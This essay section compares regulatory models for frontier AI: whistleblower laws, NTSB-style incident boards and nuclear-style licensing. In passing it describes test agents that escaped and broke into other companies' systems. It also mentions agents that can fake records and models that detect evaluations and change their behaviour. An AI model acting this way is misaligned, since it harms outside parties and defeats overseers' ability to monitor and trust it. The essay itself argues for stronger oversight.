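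Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York has no whistleblower provisions. It also presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who reports, as an advance on California's SB 53, but SB 53 already contains nearly identical wording. California's protection is arguably stronger, because the Illinois Act does not include the same burden-of-proof rule.

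### What a company cannot supply for itself

OpenAI has the logs, the engineers and the 35-second brake, and no government agency is likely to match those resources soon. But OpenAI can't provide a reviewer who would lose nothing by finding the company at fault. Even Wijk and colleagues, who corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, had to work within limits the company set.

A company also has no right to accept a risk on other people's behalf. OpenAI's staff could reasonably decide how much danger to their own systems to accept for a test, but Hugging Face and the other companies affected never agreed to accept any. A better internal review would not have given them a say. A public body can claim to speak for them if voters can ultimately change its mandate or its leaders.

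Each company also sees only its own failures. If three developers each have one agent escape from a test, each may treat it as bad luck. Someone who received all three reports might notice that the same kind of reward in training came before every escape.

### Air-accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board, which reconstructed the Uber crash in Tempe, also investigates air accidents in the United States. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can compel evidence, and it publishes its findings. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute them.

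Manufacturers and airlines take part because they understand the equipment, but the board leads the investigation and decides its scope. This division of roles is the feature most worth copying. An AI board could have had help from OpenAI's engineers and still asked why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. The flight recorder requirement would also transfer well. A similar rule could require developers to keep tamper-resistant logs of what their agents do, stored where the agents can't reach them.

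Other parts of the aviation model would need changes. An airliner crash cannot be hidden, but a developer may not know that its agents have broken into a computer system, as OpenAI at first did not. Developers would therefore have to be under a strong duty to report incidents, including near misses, to an AI board. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for aviation in the United States since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

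The evidence is also different, and harder to trust because agents can fake records. But unlike crash investigators, an AI board could put the same model back into the same situation hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. To make this possible, the developer has to preserve the model, the surrounding software and the original instructions.

The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration must reply to those it receives, and can either turn them into binding rules or refuse. A similar board for AI would need a regulator to receive its recommendations, but the United States currently has no federal licensing body for frontier models. Without a regulator, the board could publish its findings but would have to rely on public embarrassment to get developers to act on them.

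### Nuclear operators

In the United States, a nuclear operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for each reactor before running it. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at the plants. As a condition of the licence, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance, in addition to the shared pool described in the section on liability rules. Insurers also inspect the plants because their money is at stake.

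In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the company was later fined $1.25 million. That fine was about the same as California's current maximum for frontier AI developers, but the company could not treat the violation as a minor expense because the regulator could also keep the plant shut.

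A licence for frontier developers could similarly require insurance, competent staff and inspectors with access to the logs. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 could have heard about the message board from one team and the security alert from another. Illinois requires auditors to visit once a year, so they would probably have arrived too early or too late.

Nuclear safety standards would be harder to copy. Engineers understand reactors well enough to calculate how much cooling one needs, but nobody can calculate how likely a model is to attack a stranger's server. Tests are an imperfect substitute because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes, recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. (The section on the AGI clause covers whether overseers can judge systems much more able than themselves.) Rost rates accountability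 for AI medical devices as strong because the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence beforehand and can order recalls. It had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, but most of them do one narrow job, such as reading a scan, and none used generative AI. The comparison therefore supports licensing in principle but doesn't show that it would work for a general-purpose model.

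Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI model can be copied and run elsewhere by anyone with enough computers. Licences would bind the few companies with the largest data centres but do little about an open model from abroad. They could also protect those companies from competitors that can't afford the required insurance.

The timing of the licence matters most. A regulator that approved models only before their release would have had no say over OpenAI's unreleased research model. Nuclear regulators license the operator and the site, which suits this case better because the licence covers what happens inside the building. Under this approach, a frontier developer would need a licence before training or testing a dangerous model, and could lose it for leaving the network open.
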